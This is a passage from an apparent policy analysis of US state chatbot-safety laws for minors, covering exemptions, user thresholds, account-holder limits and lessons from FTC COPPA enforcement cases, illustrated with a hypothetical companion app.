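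| "Unable to respond" | New York, 2026 | A reply on an outside topic | Restrict the bot or define its purpose broadly |

The condition is hard for honest businesses to meet, too. An old scripted menu would meet it easily, but a language model can answer questions on almost anything, so a shop has to restrict it with instructions and filters, which sometimes fail. Suppose a shop's bot receives 100 off-topic messages a day and its filter stops 99% of them. The bot still answers one a day, so it is not literally "unable" to respond. A court might accept a reasonable filter, but the law doesn't mention reasonable measures here.

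Emergencies pose a second difficulty. If a customer tells a returns bot that she wants to die, giving her a hotline number is a response on an outside topic. S9051B has no exception for this, so a cautious company might program the bot to say only that it can't help. The attorney general can issue rules under the law and could clarify that a company keeps its exemption if its bot makes a crisis referral.

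Operators also have some control over the "specified purpose". Very few topics fall outside a purpose like "making everyday life more efficient", whereas almost every topic falls outside "tracking parcels". A court could reject a purpose that broad, but the dispute would again be about wording. The exemption for internal purposes and employee productivity has no "unable to respond" condition. Bramble's operator could sell it to a restaurant chain as a staff wellbeing tool and argue that its conversations with 17-year-old waiters are internal.

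The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) tried a narrower version of the same idea. As the House amended it in April, the bill exempted narrow-topic tools and voice assistants only if they could not generate sexually explicit material or "maintain dialogue related to suicidal ideation or self-harm". A company can more easily block a short list of subjects than every subject outside a stated purpose, and an investigator can test whether it has done so. But the exemption allows everything not on the list, so the pop singer bot could tell a 13-year-old that it missed her and still be exempt.

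The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) later replaced "maintain" with "encourage" in the clause on voice assistants. Under that wording, a voice assistant could answer a suicidal user and refer her to help. The amendment did not make the same change for narrow-topic tools.

### Embedded chatbots and the six-state dispute

Nebraska and Idaho both exempt a chatbot that is "a feature within another software application" that is not itself a conversational AI service. The last condition could apply to either the feature or the larger application. If it applied to the feature, the exemption would excuse only products that the law doesn't cover anyway, so the better reading is that it applies to the larger application. On that reading, a chatbot inside a photo-sharing app is exempt regardless of how it talks to children.

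Bramble's formal redesign would be to build a diary around the chat. A minimal diary would be risky, because an enforcer could say that the whole app still primarily simulates conversation. A company that already runs a popular social network or email service avoids this problem because it can add a companion to a product that plainly does something else.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled one another. All six followed the structure of Oregon's new law, but all except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots housed inside another service. Transformer noted that this exemption could cover companies such as Meta and Google. The bills also restricted who could sue, in some cases to the attorney general alone. They limited the duties toward minors as well, for example to account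 holders in Arizona and to users known with "reasonable certainty" to be minors in Hawaii.

Google had voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing that month. In Nebraska, Google's representative, Tim Hruza, testified in favour alongside the Greater Omaha Chamber and the trade group Tech Nebraska. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists no opponents. It records that the committee added the customer service exemption by amendment, but it does not identify who asked for the exemption.

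Critics saw a coordinated campaign. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply bill text, then use proxy groups to create an appearance of local support. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that weak laws would risk "cementing the status quo" because legislators would believe they had fixed the problem. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it works with lawmakers on individual provisions.

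Repeated wording across five states is good evidence of a common source. The evidence that Google was that source is circumstantial, since neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about its role. Google did, however, publicly back bills with an exemption that could benefit it. By the autumn, the six bills had fared very differently.

| Bill in March | Embedded exemption in March | Outcome |
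|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2311 | Yes | Vetoed |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Yes | Signed May 29, after the legislature rewrote the exemptions |
| Georgia SB 540 | No | Georgia had a companion law by September |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Yes | Sent to the governor; Hawaii had a companion law in force by September |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Yes | Enacted with the exemption intact |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Yes | Enacted through another bill with the exemption intact |

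MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported that Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed the Arizona bill. Transformer had thought Nebraska's LB 1185 likely to die in committee, but LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026) shows that legislators moved its provisions into a bill on the privacy of farm data, which the governor approved in April. Nebraska kept the exemptions for embedded chatbots, narrow topics and voice assistants without adding a test of what the chatbot can do. Idaho kept them too, and its Senate added the more carefully drafted video game exemption.

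Colorado's legislature went furthest in rewriting the exemptions. The House removed the embedded exemption. The Senate committee then restored it, but not for chatbots designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage dependence, or for features of a social media platform. Under that wording, a help assistant in a spreadsheet would be exempt, but neither Bramble inside a diary nor a chatbot inside a large social network would be. The committee also broadened an exemption for school tools by deleting the words "narrowly tailored".

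The Senate adopted four more amendments to the committee text on the floor three days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Two lawyers, Fox and Shah (2026), titled their article on the law *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, which suggests how much they think depends on the exclusions.

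Mothers Against Media Addiction, the National Parents Union and the Social Media Victims Law Center opposed the rewritten bill at the May hearing, while the Colorado PTA and Healthier Colorado, a health advocacy group, supported it (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary For HB26-1263*, 2026). Murray reported in the Denver Post (*New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*) that after the signing, Healthier Colorado called the law the strongest of its kind in the country, while some advocates of tight regulation thought the final version was too weak.

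### User thresholds

Some bills exempted providers by size rather than by product. Gluck and Fryc's chart from February lists two, Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083, that covered a chatbot only if it had at least one million monthly active users, gave human-like responses and was likely to be used by minors. A Virginia proposal set the threshold at 500,000 monthly users.

None of these thresholds appears to have become part of a companion law. Virginia and Utah were not among the twelve states with such laws by September. Nebraska enacted its chatbot rules through LB 525, which has no minimum number of users.

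A law with a 500,000-user threshold would cover Bramble, which has 600,000 monthly users, including 60,000 minors. A one-million-user threshold would exempt it and leave those minors without the law's protection. Having fewer users does not make a chatbot's conversations safer, and a small company may have fewer staff to notice when a bot says something dangerous.

An operator close to a threshold can also change how it counts users. Suppose 110,000 of Bramble's users open the app during the month only to dismiss a notification. If "active" means sending a message, the total drops to 490,000 and the app falls below the Virginia threshold, though it has the same users. The operator could also count only registered accounts, or only users in one state if the bill did not specify where users must be.

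Separate brands could do the same for a growing app. If Bramble reached 1.2 million users, its operator could launch a second app on the same model, with a new name and a different cartoon animal, and move half the users there, leaving each app with 600,000. The operator might not need a second company, because the Utah and Nebraska bills applied the user threshold to each chatbot. It would pay for two app store listings and two sets of advertisements, and would lose some users in the move.

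If a threshold instead counted all of a provider's users, the operator would need separate companies to stay below it. New York's 2026 law, which has no size threshold, partly addresses this tactic. Its definition of an operator includes affiliates and subsidiaries, and courts must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. But joint liability requires a violation, and if two affiliates each stayed below a user threshold, neither would have broken the law. To prevent this, a law with a threshold would have to count together the users of all affiliates and of all products built on substantially the same system.

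A law can also set a size threshold by borrowing a definition from another law. The Colorado Senate committee denied the embedded exemption to features of a "social media platform", a term defined elsewhere in state law. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of another bill describes an existing definition that requires more than 100,000 active users in Colorado, a threshold the bill would remove. If the two definitions are the same, a chatbot inside a smaller social network could still have qualified for the exemption, provided it was not designed for companionship.

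### Why legislatures keep exemptions

The case for exemptions is easiest to see in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law that has almost none. Drafted for three advocacy groups, it covers any automated system that simulates conversation, with no exclusions by product or size in its definitions. Every month, a provider would have to assess its chatbot for risks and publish information about it. The provider would also be liable for injuries the chatbot caused, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care.

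These duties have fixed costs that burden small firms most. If the monthly assessment cost $2,000 (an invented figure), or $24,000 a year, Bramble would pay 4 cents a year for each of its 600,000 monthly users. A florist whose ordering bot handles 300 conversations a month would pay $6.67 per conversation, possibly more than its profit on a bunch of tulips. The florist would probably remove the bot, which wouldn't make any child safer.

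More businesses are ending up in the florist's position. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects that every company will soon deal with consumers through some kind of chatbot, and warns that one built to encourage brand loyalty could meet Washington's definition of a companion. Washington also lets individuals sue, so a retailer whose bot greets returning customers by name might reasonably want an exemption.

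The advocates reply that a product's label is a poor guide to its risks. Their model bill deliberately covers all chatbots and includes adult users because lawsuits have alleged serious harm to people of all ages. This is a strong argument against exempting a companion chatbot because it is part of a larger app, but a weak one against exempting a bot that can only track parcels. The florist's bot would meet a condition like New York's if, apart from rare filter failures, it could talk only about flowers.

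User thresholds are harder to defend for duties that cost little, such as automatic referral to a crisis line, than for an independent audit, which could cost a small provider more than it earns. A legislature could therefore apply the threshold only to the audit. Bramble's operator might still split the app in two to avoid the audit fee, but both apps would have to refer a suicidal teenager to help.

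## Rules that protect only account holders

A chatbot law can cover Bramble and still protect few of its teenage users. In several states, most of an operator's duties toward minors apply only to those with accounts. Those duties do not cover a 14-year-old who chats without registering, even if the operator knows her age.

The Arizona Senate's version of *House Bill 2311* (2026) defines an account holder as someone "who has, or opens, an account or profile" to use the service, and a minor as someone the operator actually knows, or is reasonably certain, to be under 18. The duties toward a "minor account holder" apply only when a user meets both definitions, so they don't cover a child without an account or a registered child whose age the operator doesn't know.

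The bill passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it on June 19, 2026. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, she objected in her veto message that the bill prevented families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's ability to bring actions. She did not mention the account-holder wording, which three other states have enacted in similar form.

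| Bill | Status | Minors who receive the main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2311 | Vetoed June 19, 2026 | Known minors with accounts |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Takes effect July 1, 2027 | Known minors with accounts |
| Nebraska LB 525 | Takes effect July 1, 2027 | Known minors with accounts |
| Iowa SF 2417 | Applies from July 1, 2027 | Known minors, for some duties only if they have accounts |
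| Colorado HB 1263 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Known minors, with or without accounts |
| Georgia SB 540 | Takes effect July 1, 2027 | Minors the operator knows or should know about, with or without accounts |

The U.S. Congress' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a House bill from June, would also protect minor account holders with required notices and a ban on unpredictable rewards.

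### What a child without an account loses

The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) gives every user a few protections. The operator must have a protocol for referring people who mention suicide to a crisis service, and must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled. The operator also may not program the chatbot to say that it provides professional mental health care.

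Idaho's other protections depend on the user having an account. For minor account holders, the operator must take reasonable measures against sexual images, sexual objectification, romantic role play and statements that simulate emotional dependence. It may not give them rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them chatting. If Bramble told a logged-out 14-year-old that it couldn't bear the evenings without her, the law would not require the operator to act. The Nebraska Legislature divided the duties the same way.

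Arizona's bill would have given logged-out users even less protection than Idaho's law. It required a protocol for any "user prompt" about suicide or self-harm, but the operator's duty to make reasonable efforts to refer people to a crisis service covered only "the account holder". The bill was broader than Idaho's law in another respect, because its measures against sexual content protected account holders of every age.

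Iowa limits only some of its protections for minors to account holders. The Iowa Legislature's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* bans unpredictable rewards for a "minor user", who needs no account. Its rule against statements that make the bot seem human, which extends to romantic role play between an adult and a minor, also doesn't mention accounts in its opening words. But its rule against sexual images protects only minor account holders. A logged-out 14-year-old in Iowa therefore has some protection from a bot that plays her adult boyfriend, but the statute doesn't protect her from one that sends her explicit pictures. The distinction has no obvious reason and may be a drafting accident.

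### How minors end up outside the definition

The simplest way around a rule that protects only account holders is to let people use the chatbot without logging in. OpenAI began allowing this for ChatGPT in April 2024. Logged-out users could not save their conversations or set standing instructions for the bot, and OpenAI said it blocked a wider range of prompts for them. Google and Microsoft have also offered logged-out versions of Gemini and Copilot, while Anthropic has required an account for Claude. OpenAI's change came well before the account-holder laws, so it can't have been a response to them. A company may also drop registration because sign-up forms put people off.

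Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that limiting protections to account holders is a "technical loophole". Some safety advocates worry that a company could have good reason to think a user is a child but have no duty to protect her because she never registered.

Guest modes are harder to classify. Suppose Bramble lets a visitor choose a nickname and a cartoon animal, then restores both the next time she opens the app. The statutes refer to "an account or profile" and define neither word. An enforcer could argue that a nickname, a picture and a stored conversation amount to a profile. The operator would answer that she never opened one, though in Arizona, Idaho and Nebraska the wording also covers a person who "has" a profile. The enforcer's argument seems stronger if Bramble keeps the record on its own servers than if the record never leaves her phone.

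A child may also use a parent's account. Under Idaho's wording, one could argue that a daughter who uses her mother's login every day "has" an account. That argument is harder to make in Iowa, which defines the account holder as the individual to whom the account or profile "belongs", because the login belongs to the mother. If the service lets a family create a separate profile for each member, as many video services do, the daughter's profile could belong to her. If everyone shares one profile, she probably falls outside Iowa's definition, even if she has told the bot that she is 14 and borrowing her mother's phone.

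Last, Bramble could answer messages inside another company's messaging app, where its users already have accounts. An enforcer could argue that a teenager who messages Bramble is using that account "to use" a conversational AI service. Bramble's operator could reply that she opened the account to talk to her friends and has no account with Bramble. Signing in to Bramble with a Google account is different, because that normally creates a Bramble account too.

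### Bramble makes accounts optional

Suppose a rule like Idaho's applied to all 60,000 of Bramble's minor users. At first, the operator requires everyone to register and knows the age of one in three registered minors, so it owes the minors' protections to 20,000 of them.

The operator then adds a button that says "Start chatting". If 70% of the minors use the button and never register, 18,000 still have accounts. If the operator knows the same share of them to be minors as before, it owes the protections to 6,000. The other 14,000 whom the rule used to protect now have no account, and the bot talks to them as it did before.

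Bramble could drop accounts and keep the features that make it absorbing. The app can store the conversation on the user's phone, so the bot still appears to remember her, and it can display an evening check-in without identifying her. She would lose her history if she lost the phone, and the operator would still want accounts for subscribers. Otherwise the service could stay much the same, which makes this a formal redesign.

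Whether making accounts optional saves money depends on the penalties, which are low. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska each cap civil penalties at $500,000 per operator, or $1.5 million across the three. The formal redesign in the earlier table cost Bramble $400,000 a year. Leaving aside damages and court orders, a redesign at that price is cheaper than ignoring the three laws only if the chance of paying the full amount is above about 27%. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty would be $150,000. Making accounts optional might cost much less than $400,000, though, and could even bring in users.

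### Why legislators tie duties to accounts

Some protections work only if the user has an account. If a parent turns off late-night notifications on Monday, the service has to recognise the same child on Tuesday. An account also usually holds a birth date, and if a child enters her real one, the operator knows she is a minor. An investigator can then ask for a list of accounts whose birth dates show a user under 18 and check whether the right settings were on for each, but no such list exists for logged-out visitors.

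Another reason is privacy, since a rule that protects children whether or not they have accounts may push companies to identify every user. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress raised this objection to Hawaii's bill, telling Transformer that there is "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". Arizona's legislators shared the concern. According to the Arizona State Senate, the final bill barred operators from making access depend on a digital identification system for age verification unless federal law expressly required it. The bill defined such systems to include facial age estimation as well as government documents. Under the bill, the rules on age checks did not require operators to mandate accounts or to prohibit anonymous use.

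Arizona's legislature also barred the attorney general from expanding the requirements through rules, guidance or settlements. If Arizona companies had moved children to logged-out chat, the state would have needed a new statute to regulate those chats.

These reasons justify tying some duties to accounts, but Idaho's law does this for nearly all of its duties toward minors. An operator can filter out sexual role play and give notice that the bot is AI even in a single conversation with a stranger. Suppose a logged-out user writes "I'm 14 and I can't sleep", and that this is enough to give the operator knowledge of her age. Colorado's law, unlike Idaho's, would require the operator to switch on the filter for the rest of the conversation, which it could do without learning her name.

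Exempting logged-out users is easier to justify when the chatbot keeps no memory of them between sessions, because it is hard to form a long attachment to it. OpenAI's stricter filters show that a company can choose to make its logged-out version more cautious than its main one, but Idaho's law doesn't require this.

### Parental alerts and linked accounts

Some duties in California's SB 1119 depend on accounts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the version before the committee in July, describes default alerts to parents. If a child's account is linked to a parent's and shows a substantial risk of serious harm, the operator must notify the parent within 12 hours. If a 15-year-old without a linked account described a plan to hurt herself, the operator would still have to refer her to a crisis service once it determined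 that she was at risk, but it would have no parent to notify.

The same version limited a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the settings. Logged-out use undermines the daily limit. If Bramble can't identify the visitor at 8 p.m. as the child who used up her two hours after school, it can't stop her from starting again. The operator might owe her the limit in principle, since the law has separate provisions on age, but it would need some way to recognise her.

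Linking also depends on families. The bill required operators to promote parental controls and to tell a parent promptly if a child modified or disabled one. The notice helps when a teenager changes a setting, but it doesn't clearly help when she logs out and continues in another browser window. The bill also required operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent might be notified. The warning is fair to the child, but it gives a child who fears her parents a reason to log out before she says something serious.

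Another problem with parent-managed accounts is that they can let a child start using a chatbot before a parent has agreed. In spring 2025, Google told parents who used Family Link, its system for supervising children's accounts, that children under 13 would be able to use Gemini. Parents could switch off access, but if they did nothing, the child could turn Gemini on and Google would notify the parent afterwards. Google said it would not use these children's data to train its models.

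Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center led a coalition that asked Google to stop and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They argued that telling parents how to opt out was not the verifiable consent COPPA requires. As Google could point out, a supervised account does give a parent more control than they would have if the child lied about her age or chatted logged out. The groups' objection still has force, because a parent who set up an account for email and homework has not necessarily agreed to a chatbot. The account link establishes that the user is a child and identifies a parent to ask, but it doesn't show that the parent has consented.

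### Australia's ban on accounts

The best large test of an account-based rule comes from social media. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required certain platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. Penalties of up to A$49.5 million apply to companies, not to children or parents. The law still lets under-16s view anything a platform shows without a login.

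In January 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that platforms had reported removing or restricting about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s. This shows that large platforms can act against accounts quickly when a law requires it, which supports the claim that the trigger is easy to apply.

The total is a poor measure of how many children stopped using the services. Australia has about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so the platforms closed or restricted nearly two accounts for each of them. Many children must have held several accounts, and some accounts were probably dormant. The total would still include a child who opened a new account with a false birth date, and no account figure would include one who kept watching YouTube logged out. To measure the law's effect on use, researchers would have to survey children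 separately about old accounts, new accounts, borrowed accounts and logged-out viewing, and some children would have reason to hide the first three.

YouTube objected that the law would make its service less safe for children, because parental controls and reminders to take a break work only for people who are signed in. The company had an interest in keeping its young users, but it is right that a child who watches logged out loses these protections. Defenders of the law can reply that she also loses her subscriptions and can no longer post or comment, and that this should make the service less absorbing.

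That reply is weaker for chatbots. A social network offers teenagers little of what draws them to it if they don't have an account, since they can't message friends or collect followers. A chatbot's main attraction is the conversation, and a company can offer all of that to a logged-out user. A state law that barred minors from holding chatbot accounts but didn't restrict logged-out chat would probably change their behaviour less than a similar rule for Instagram would.

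### Requiring an account from everyone

The federal GUARD Act would instead make every user of a covered chatbot create an account and verify their age before using it, according to the Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*. This would eliminate logged-out chat and guest modes. A Florida bill with a similar requirement for companion chatbots died in committee on March 13, according to LobbyTools' *SB 1344 Companion Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026).

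A mandate would end the dispute over who counts as an account holder, and Bramble's operator could no longer benefit from a "Start chatting" button. The mandate would do less about shared accounts, because if a mother verifies her age and leaves the app open on the family tablet, her son can talk to a companion meant for adults.

The main objection to the mandate is its effect on adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that companies could not rely on users to state their own ages, and in practice would have to collect government IDs, financial data or biometric identifiers. In an earlier piece, EFF argued that no method of age verification is "safe", and that only the biggest companies could afford to verify everyone. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, adds that the mandate threatens anonymous speech. Someone might not ask a chatbot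 how to leave a violent husband, or whether a symptom means HIV, if she must first identify herself.

Supporters could answer part of the privacy objection by having an outside service check the user's age and send the chatbot company only the result, "over 18", so that the company never sees a passport. The company would still have an account linking everything the user asked, and a leak or subpoena could expose the whole record. The risk depends partly on how much the company stores. The mandate covers both people who talk to a companion every night and people who use a chatbot once to fix a spreadsheet formula, and the second group's loss of privacy does very little to protect children.

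### Covering users without accounts

Legislators can also widen the definition of an account holder to include people who haven't registered. The Florida Senate's *Committee Amendment* (2026) to another bill, SB 482, included anyone the platform identified "by a unique identifier" while they were using it. A Louisiana Legislature bill, the *Protecting Minors from Chatbot Harm Act*, used nearly the same words. Websites commonly identify a logged-out visitor by storing a random string of characters in her browser and reading it back when she returns. If Bramble did this, she would be an account holder even if she had never registered.

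The operator could escape the definition only by no longer identifying visitors, even within a visit. Most online services need an identifier to send each reply to the right person, so the definition would cover almost everyone. Bramble could not learn a visitor's age from the identifier, and the visitor could get a new one by clearing her browser's data. Florida's bill passed the Senate 35 to 2 and died in the House on March 13, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 482* (2026).

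Other states protect users instead. The Colorado General Assembly extended its age-estimation duty to "other users" as well as account holders, and the protections for minors apply to both groups once the operator knows that someone is a minor. It is harder to estimate the age of a person who arrives without a name or a history, and the operator may have to repeat the estimate at every visit. Hawaii's SB 3001, which became law on July 14, protects "users and minor users", according to Civil Beat's *SB 3001* (2026).

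Georgia drew the line between users and account holders most carefully. An earlier version of the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 540* used the terms "minor account" and "minor account holder". In the final text, *Senate Bill 540*, the rules on sexual content, romantic role play, secrecy and emotional pressure protect any user the operator knows, or reasonably should have known, to be a minor. Only the tools for managing screen time, privacy and other settings depend on an account. This division lets logged-out adults stay anonymous and removes most of what Bramble would gain by making accounts optional.

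Georgia's definition leaves a different gap, however. It copies the three behaviours in New York's 2025 law, including memory. If Bramble's logged-out version kept no memory of users, its operator could argue that the rules written to protect logged-out children did not apply to it.

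## What COPPA enforcement shows about actual knowledge

Colorado's law protects minors who chat without registering, but only once the operator knows they are minors. Similarly, COPPA applies to services that aren't directed to children only when they have actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases over this condition show what the government offers as proof of knowledge and how a company might avoid gaining that knowledge.

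### Why it can pay not to ask

Under FTC guidance, the operator of a general-audience service does not have to investigate its users' ages. But if it asks for or otherwise collects information that "establishes that a visitor is under 13", COPPA applies, and the operator must get a parent's consent or turn the child away. A service that appeals to all ages does not count as directed to children simply because some children use it, according to FTC guidance quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

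In April 2025 the FTC published its first major update to the COPPA rule since 2013, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The FTC (2025) kept actual knowledge as the condition for covering general-audience services. Congress wrote the knowledge condition into the statute, so the FTC probably could not have replaced it with a broader one by regulation.

The incentive is clearest at the sign-up screen. Suppose 1,000 children under 13 try to join Bramble in a month, and 300 would give their real birth dates if asked.

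| Sign-up design | Children who join | Of these, children who gave a real birth date |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age in the terms, no question | 1,000 | 0 |
| Birth date asked, everyone admitted | 1,000 | 300 |
| Birth date asked, under-13s turned away for good | 700 | 0 |
| Birth date asked, under-13s turned away but 200 try again with a false date | 900 | 200, on the first attempt |

The first design is the cheapest. The operator adds one sentence to its terms, admits every child and holds no birth date that could prove it knew about any of them. The third design keeps out 300 children, but the operator loses those users and faces a COPPA case if the age screen ever breaks. If Bramble's operator cared only about cost and liability, it would not ask users their age, as long as nothing else about the app made it a service directed to children.

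### Xanga and Yelp: birth dates on file

Xanga was a blogging site whose terms required members to be at least 13. The first page of its sign-up form had a box for users to certify this. A child who left the box blank got a message instructing her to tick it, and could continue once she did. A later page asked for her date of birth. The Justice Department's complaint, *United States of America v. Xanga.com, Inc* (2006), alleges that Xanga let children create public blogs even when the date they entered showed they were under 13.

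This happened with about 1.7 million accounts in five years, though some children may have opened more than one. The government also alleged that Xanga marketed advertising space by users' age, location and sex, and sold it at least twice, which would make it hard for the company to claim it had overlooked the birth dates.

Xanga and its two founders agreed to pay $1 million, the largest COPPA penalty at the time, according to the FTC. They also had to delete the data they had collected unlawfully, give the order to certain staff and link to the FTC's safety advice for five years. The government could have sought up to $11,000 per violation, or $18.7 billion at one violation per account. The settlement came to about 59 cents an account. In *Xanga.com Busted for COPPA Violation*, the law professor Eric Goldman concluded that age limits in user agreements are "worthless" for legal compliance.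 A company can add such a limit at no cost, but it is no defence once the company's own records contradict it.

Yelp's case, eight years later, involved far fewer children and no sign of intent. The review site blocked under-13s who tried to register on its website. Its mobile apps also asked for a birth date, but from April 2009 to April 2013 they let anyone register regardless of the date given, as the FTC explained in a post for businesses. Several thousand people gave dates showing they were under 13.

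The failure seems to have been a mistake. According to Law360 (2014), the FTC alleged that an outside test had wrongly passed the age screen on the iPhone version, and that Yelp had never tested the screen on the Android version. Julie O'Neill, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Law360 that COPPA is a "strict liability statute", meaning that a company can break it without intending to. The law still depends on knowledge, but the government treated the stored birth dates as Yelp's knowledge, and its published account of the case names no employee who had read them.

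Yelp agreed to pay $450,000, according to the FTC. It also had to report on its compliance a year later and delete the data of users who had given an age of 13 or younger unless it could prove they were older. If the "several thousand" children numbered 5,000, the penalty was $90 a child, about 150 times Xanga's rate per account.

The law firm Reed Smith (2014) pointed out that the FTC did not claim that Yelp was aimed at children, even in part. The case rested on the birth-date field in the app. Without that field, the same children could have registered and Yelp could have collected the same locations and phone identifiers, but the FTC would have had no proof that Yelp knew they were children. A working age screen, like the one on Yelp's website, would also have prevented the case and would have kept some children out, but it would have taken more effort than deleting the question.

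### Musical.ly: profiles, parents and popular accounts

Musical.ly, a video app that later became TikTok, did not ask new users their age until July 2017. It therefore lacked the evidence that had decided the earlier cases. According to the complaint, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Musical.ly* (2019), the company had learned about its young users in other ways:

- Many users wrote their age, birth date or school year in the short public biography on their profile.
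- Thousands of parents complained that a child under 13 had opened an account, more than 300 of them in two weeks of September 2016.
- In December 2016 someone publicly told a co-founder that seven of the most popular users looked younger than 13. The company reviewed its other popular accounts and found 39 more.

The company then emailed all 46 of these users. It told those under 13 to say in their profiles that a parent or talent manager ran the account, and it didn't check whether this was true. The change would have made the profiles look compliant while the children kept posting.

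These 46 accounts are the best evidence of knowledge in the case because the company had examined them one by one. The biographies are weaker evidence because the complaint does not show that staff had read them all, although anyone could see them. The government did not have to rely on the biographies, because it also alleged that Musical.ly was directed to children, citing its song folders for Disney and school. The settlement therefore leaves open whether profile text alone would have been enough to prove actual knowledge.

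Musical.ly paid $5.7 million, then a record COPPA penalty. According to the FTC, the order also required the company to take down videos made by children under 13 and destroy those children's personal information. By May 2019 it had to remove any account whose holder's age it could not identify. For existing accounts, this reversed the usual incentive to avoid learning users' ages, because the company could no longer keep users whose ages it didn't know.

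### Xbox: what Microsoft did after a child answered

Microsoft asked everyone who opened an Xbox account for a birth date, so there was little doubt that it knew which users had said they were children. The dispute was about what it did next. According to the FTC, until late 2021 Microsoft asked for a phone number even after a user had given an age under 13. The user also had to accept an agreement which, until 2019, included a pre-ticked box allowing Microsoft to send promotional messages and share data with advertisers. Microsoft involved a parent only after these steps. If the parent never finished the sign-up, Microsoft kept the child's data, sometimes for years.

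In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay $20 million. According to the Justice Department's *Microsoft Agrees to Pay $20 Million Civil Penalty*, a court order required the company to get parental consent for older accounts still held by children. Microsoft also had to delete a child's sign-up data within two weeks if no parent consented.

Another term required Microsoft to tell game publishers when the personal information it sent them belonged to a child. A publisher that never asks players their age would then learn from Microsoft that a player is a child, and would have to apply COPPA to that child. A similar rule for chatbots could require app stores or providers of parent-managed accounts to tell chatbot companies which users are children, whether or not the companies want to know.

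Microsoft's case also shows that the incentive to ask for ages is weak. The company asked for ages, had a process for involving parents, and paid 20 times what Xanga had paid. A general-audience service that never asks can collect the same child's phone number and has no obligations under COPPA unless it has other evidence of her age.

### TikTok: what the company's records allegedly contained

The Justice Department sued TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, in August 2024. Its complaint, *United States of America v. ByteDance Ltd* (2024), includes every type of evidence from the earlier cases and adds internal messages and estimates of users' ages.

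TikTok asked for birth dates, but until at least late 2020, a child who entered her real one could start again and enter a false one, as in the last row of the table. Until at least May 2022, people could also join by logging in through Instagram or Google without giving TikTok an age, a route that employees called a "loophole" in early 2021. The company labelled these accounts "age unknown" and accumulated millions of them.

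The government's claims about how TikTok handled parents' complaints are more damaging. If a parent asked TikTok to delete a child's account, reviewers checked the profile for an explicit statement such as "I am 9 years old." If they found none, the company asked the parent to fill in a second form under penalty of perjury, and kept the account open if the parent didn't. In 2018 the executive responsible for child safety in the United States wrote to a senior colleague that if the parent did not reply, "we have actual knowledge of underage user and took no action!" In a sample of about 1,700 children's accounts that had drawn complaints or deletion requests, around 500 were still active in November 2021.

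From about 2020, TikTok also searched profiles for phrases such as "4th grade". Human moderators reviewed the matches, sometimes spending five to seven seconds on each account. Other moderators labelled videos that appeared to show children under 13, but until at least October 2022 the system did not pass those accounts to the team that could delete them. In a 2021 chat, employees discussed accounts that remained open after staff had marked them for deletion as underage. One wrote that "we can get in trouble" because of COPPA.

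TikTok's own analysis classified millions more Americans as 14 or younger in 2020 than there were 13- and 14-year-olds in the country. The government inferred that many of those users were under 13. Classification errors could explain part of the excess, though they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

In August 2026 TikTok and ByteDance agreed to a $400 million settlement. The Justice Department (2026) announced that they would pay $300 million at once, and $100 million more if a court ended the 2019 Musical.ly order. It announced no new conduct requirements, and credited TikTok with changes it had already made. According to the Associated Press' *TikTok settles children's privacy suit with DOJ for $400 million* (2026), ByteDance expected to earn $50 billion that year. The full settlement is 0.8% of that amount.

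Judge George Wu objected to ending the 2019 order. He wrote that he could not tell whether the settlement was a "durable remedy" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reported that at a hearing on September 21 he declined to end the order merely because the government had asked him to. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) described him as rejecting the settlement itself. On either account, the 2019 order was still in force after the hearing.

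### Which evidence a careful provider could avoid

| Type of proof | Cases | Could a provider avoid creating it? |
|---|---|---|
| Birth dates on file | Xanga, Yelp, Xbox, TikTok | Yes, by not asking |
| Complaints from parents | Musical.ly, TikTok | Only by making complaints harder to send |
| Profile content | Musical.ly, TikTok | Yes, by offering no free-text profile |
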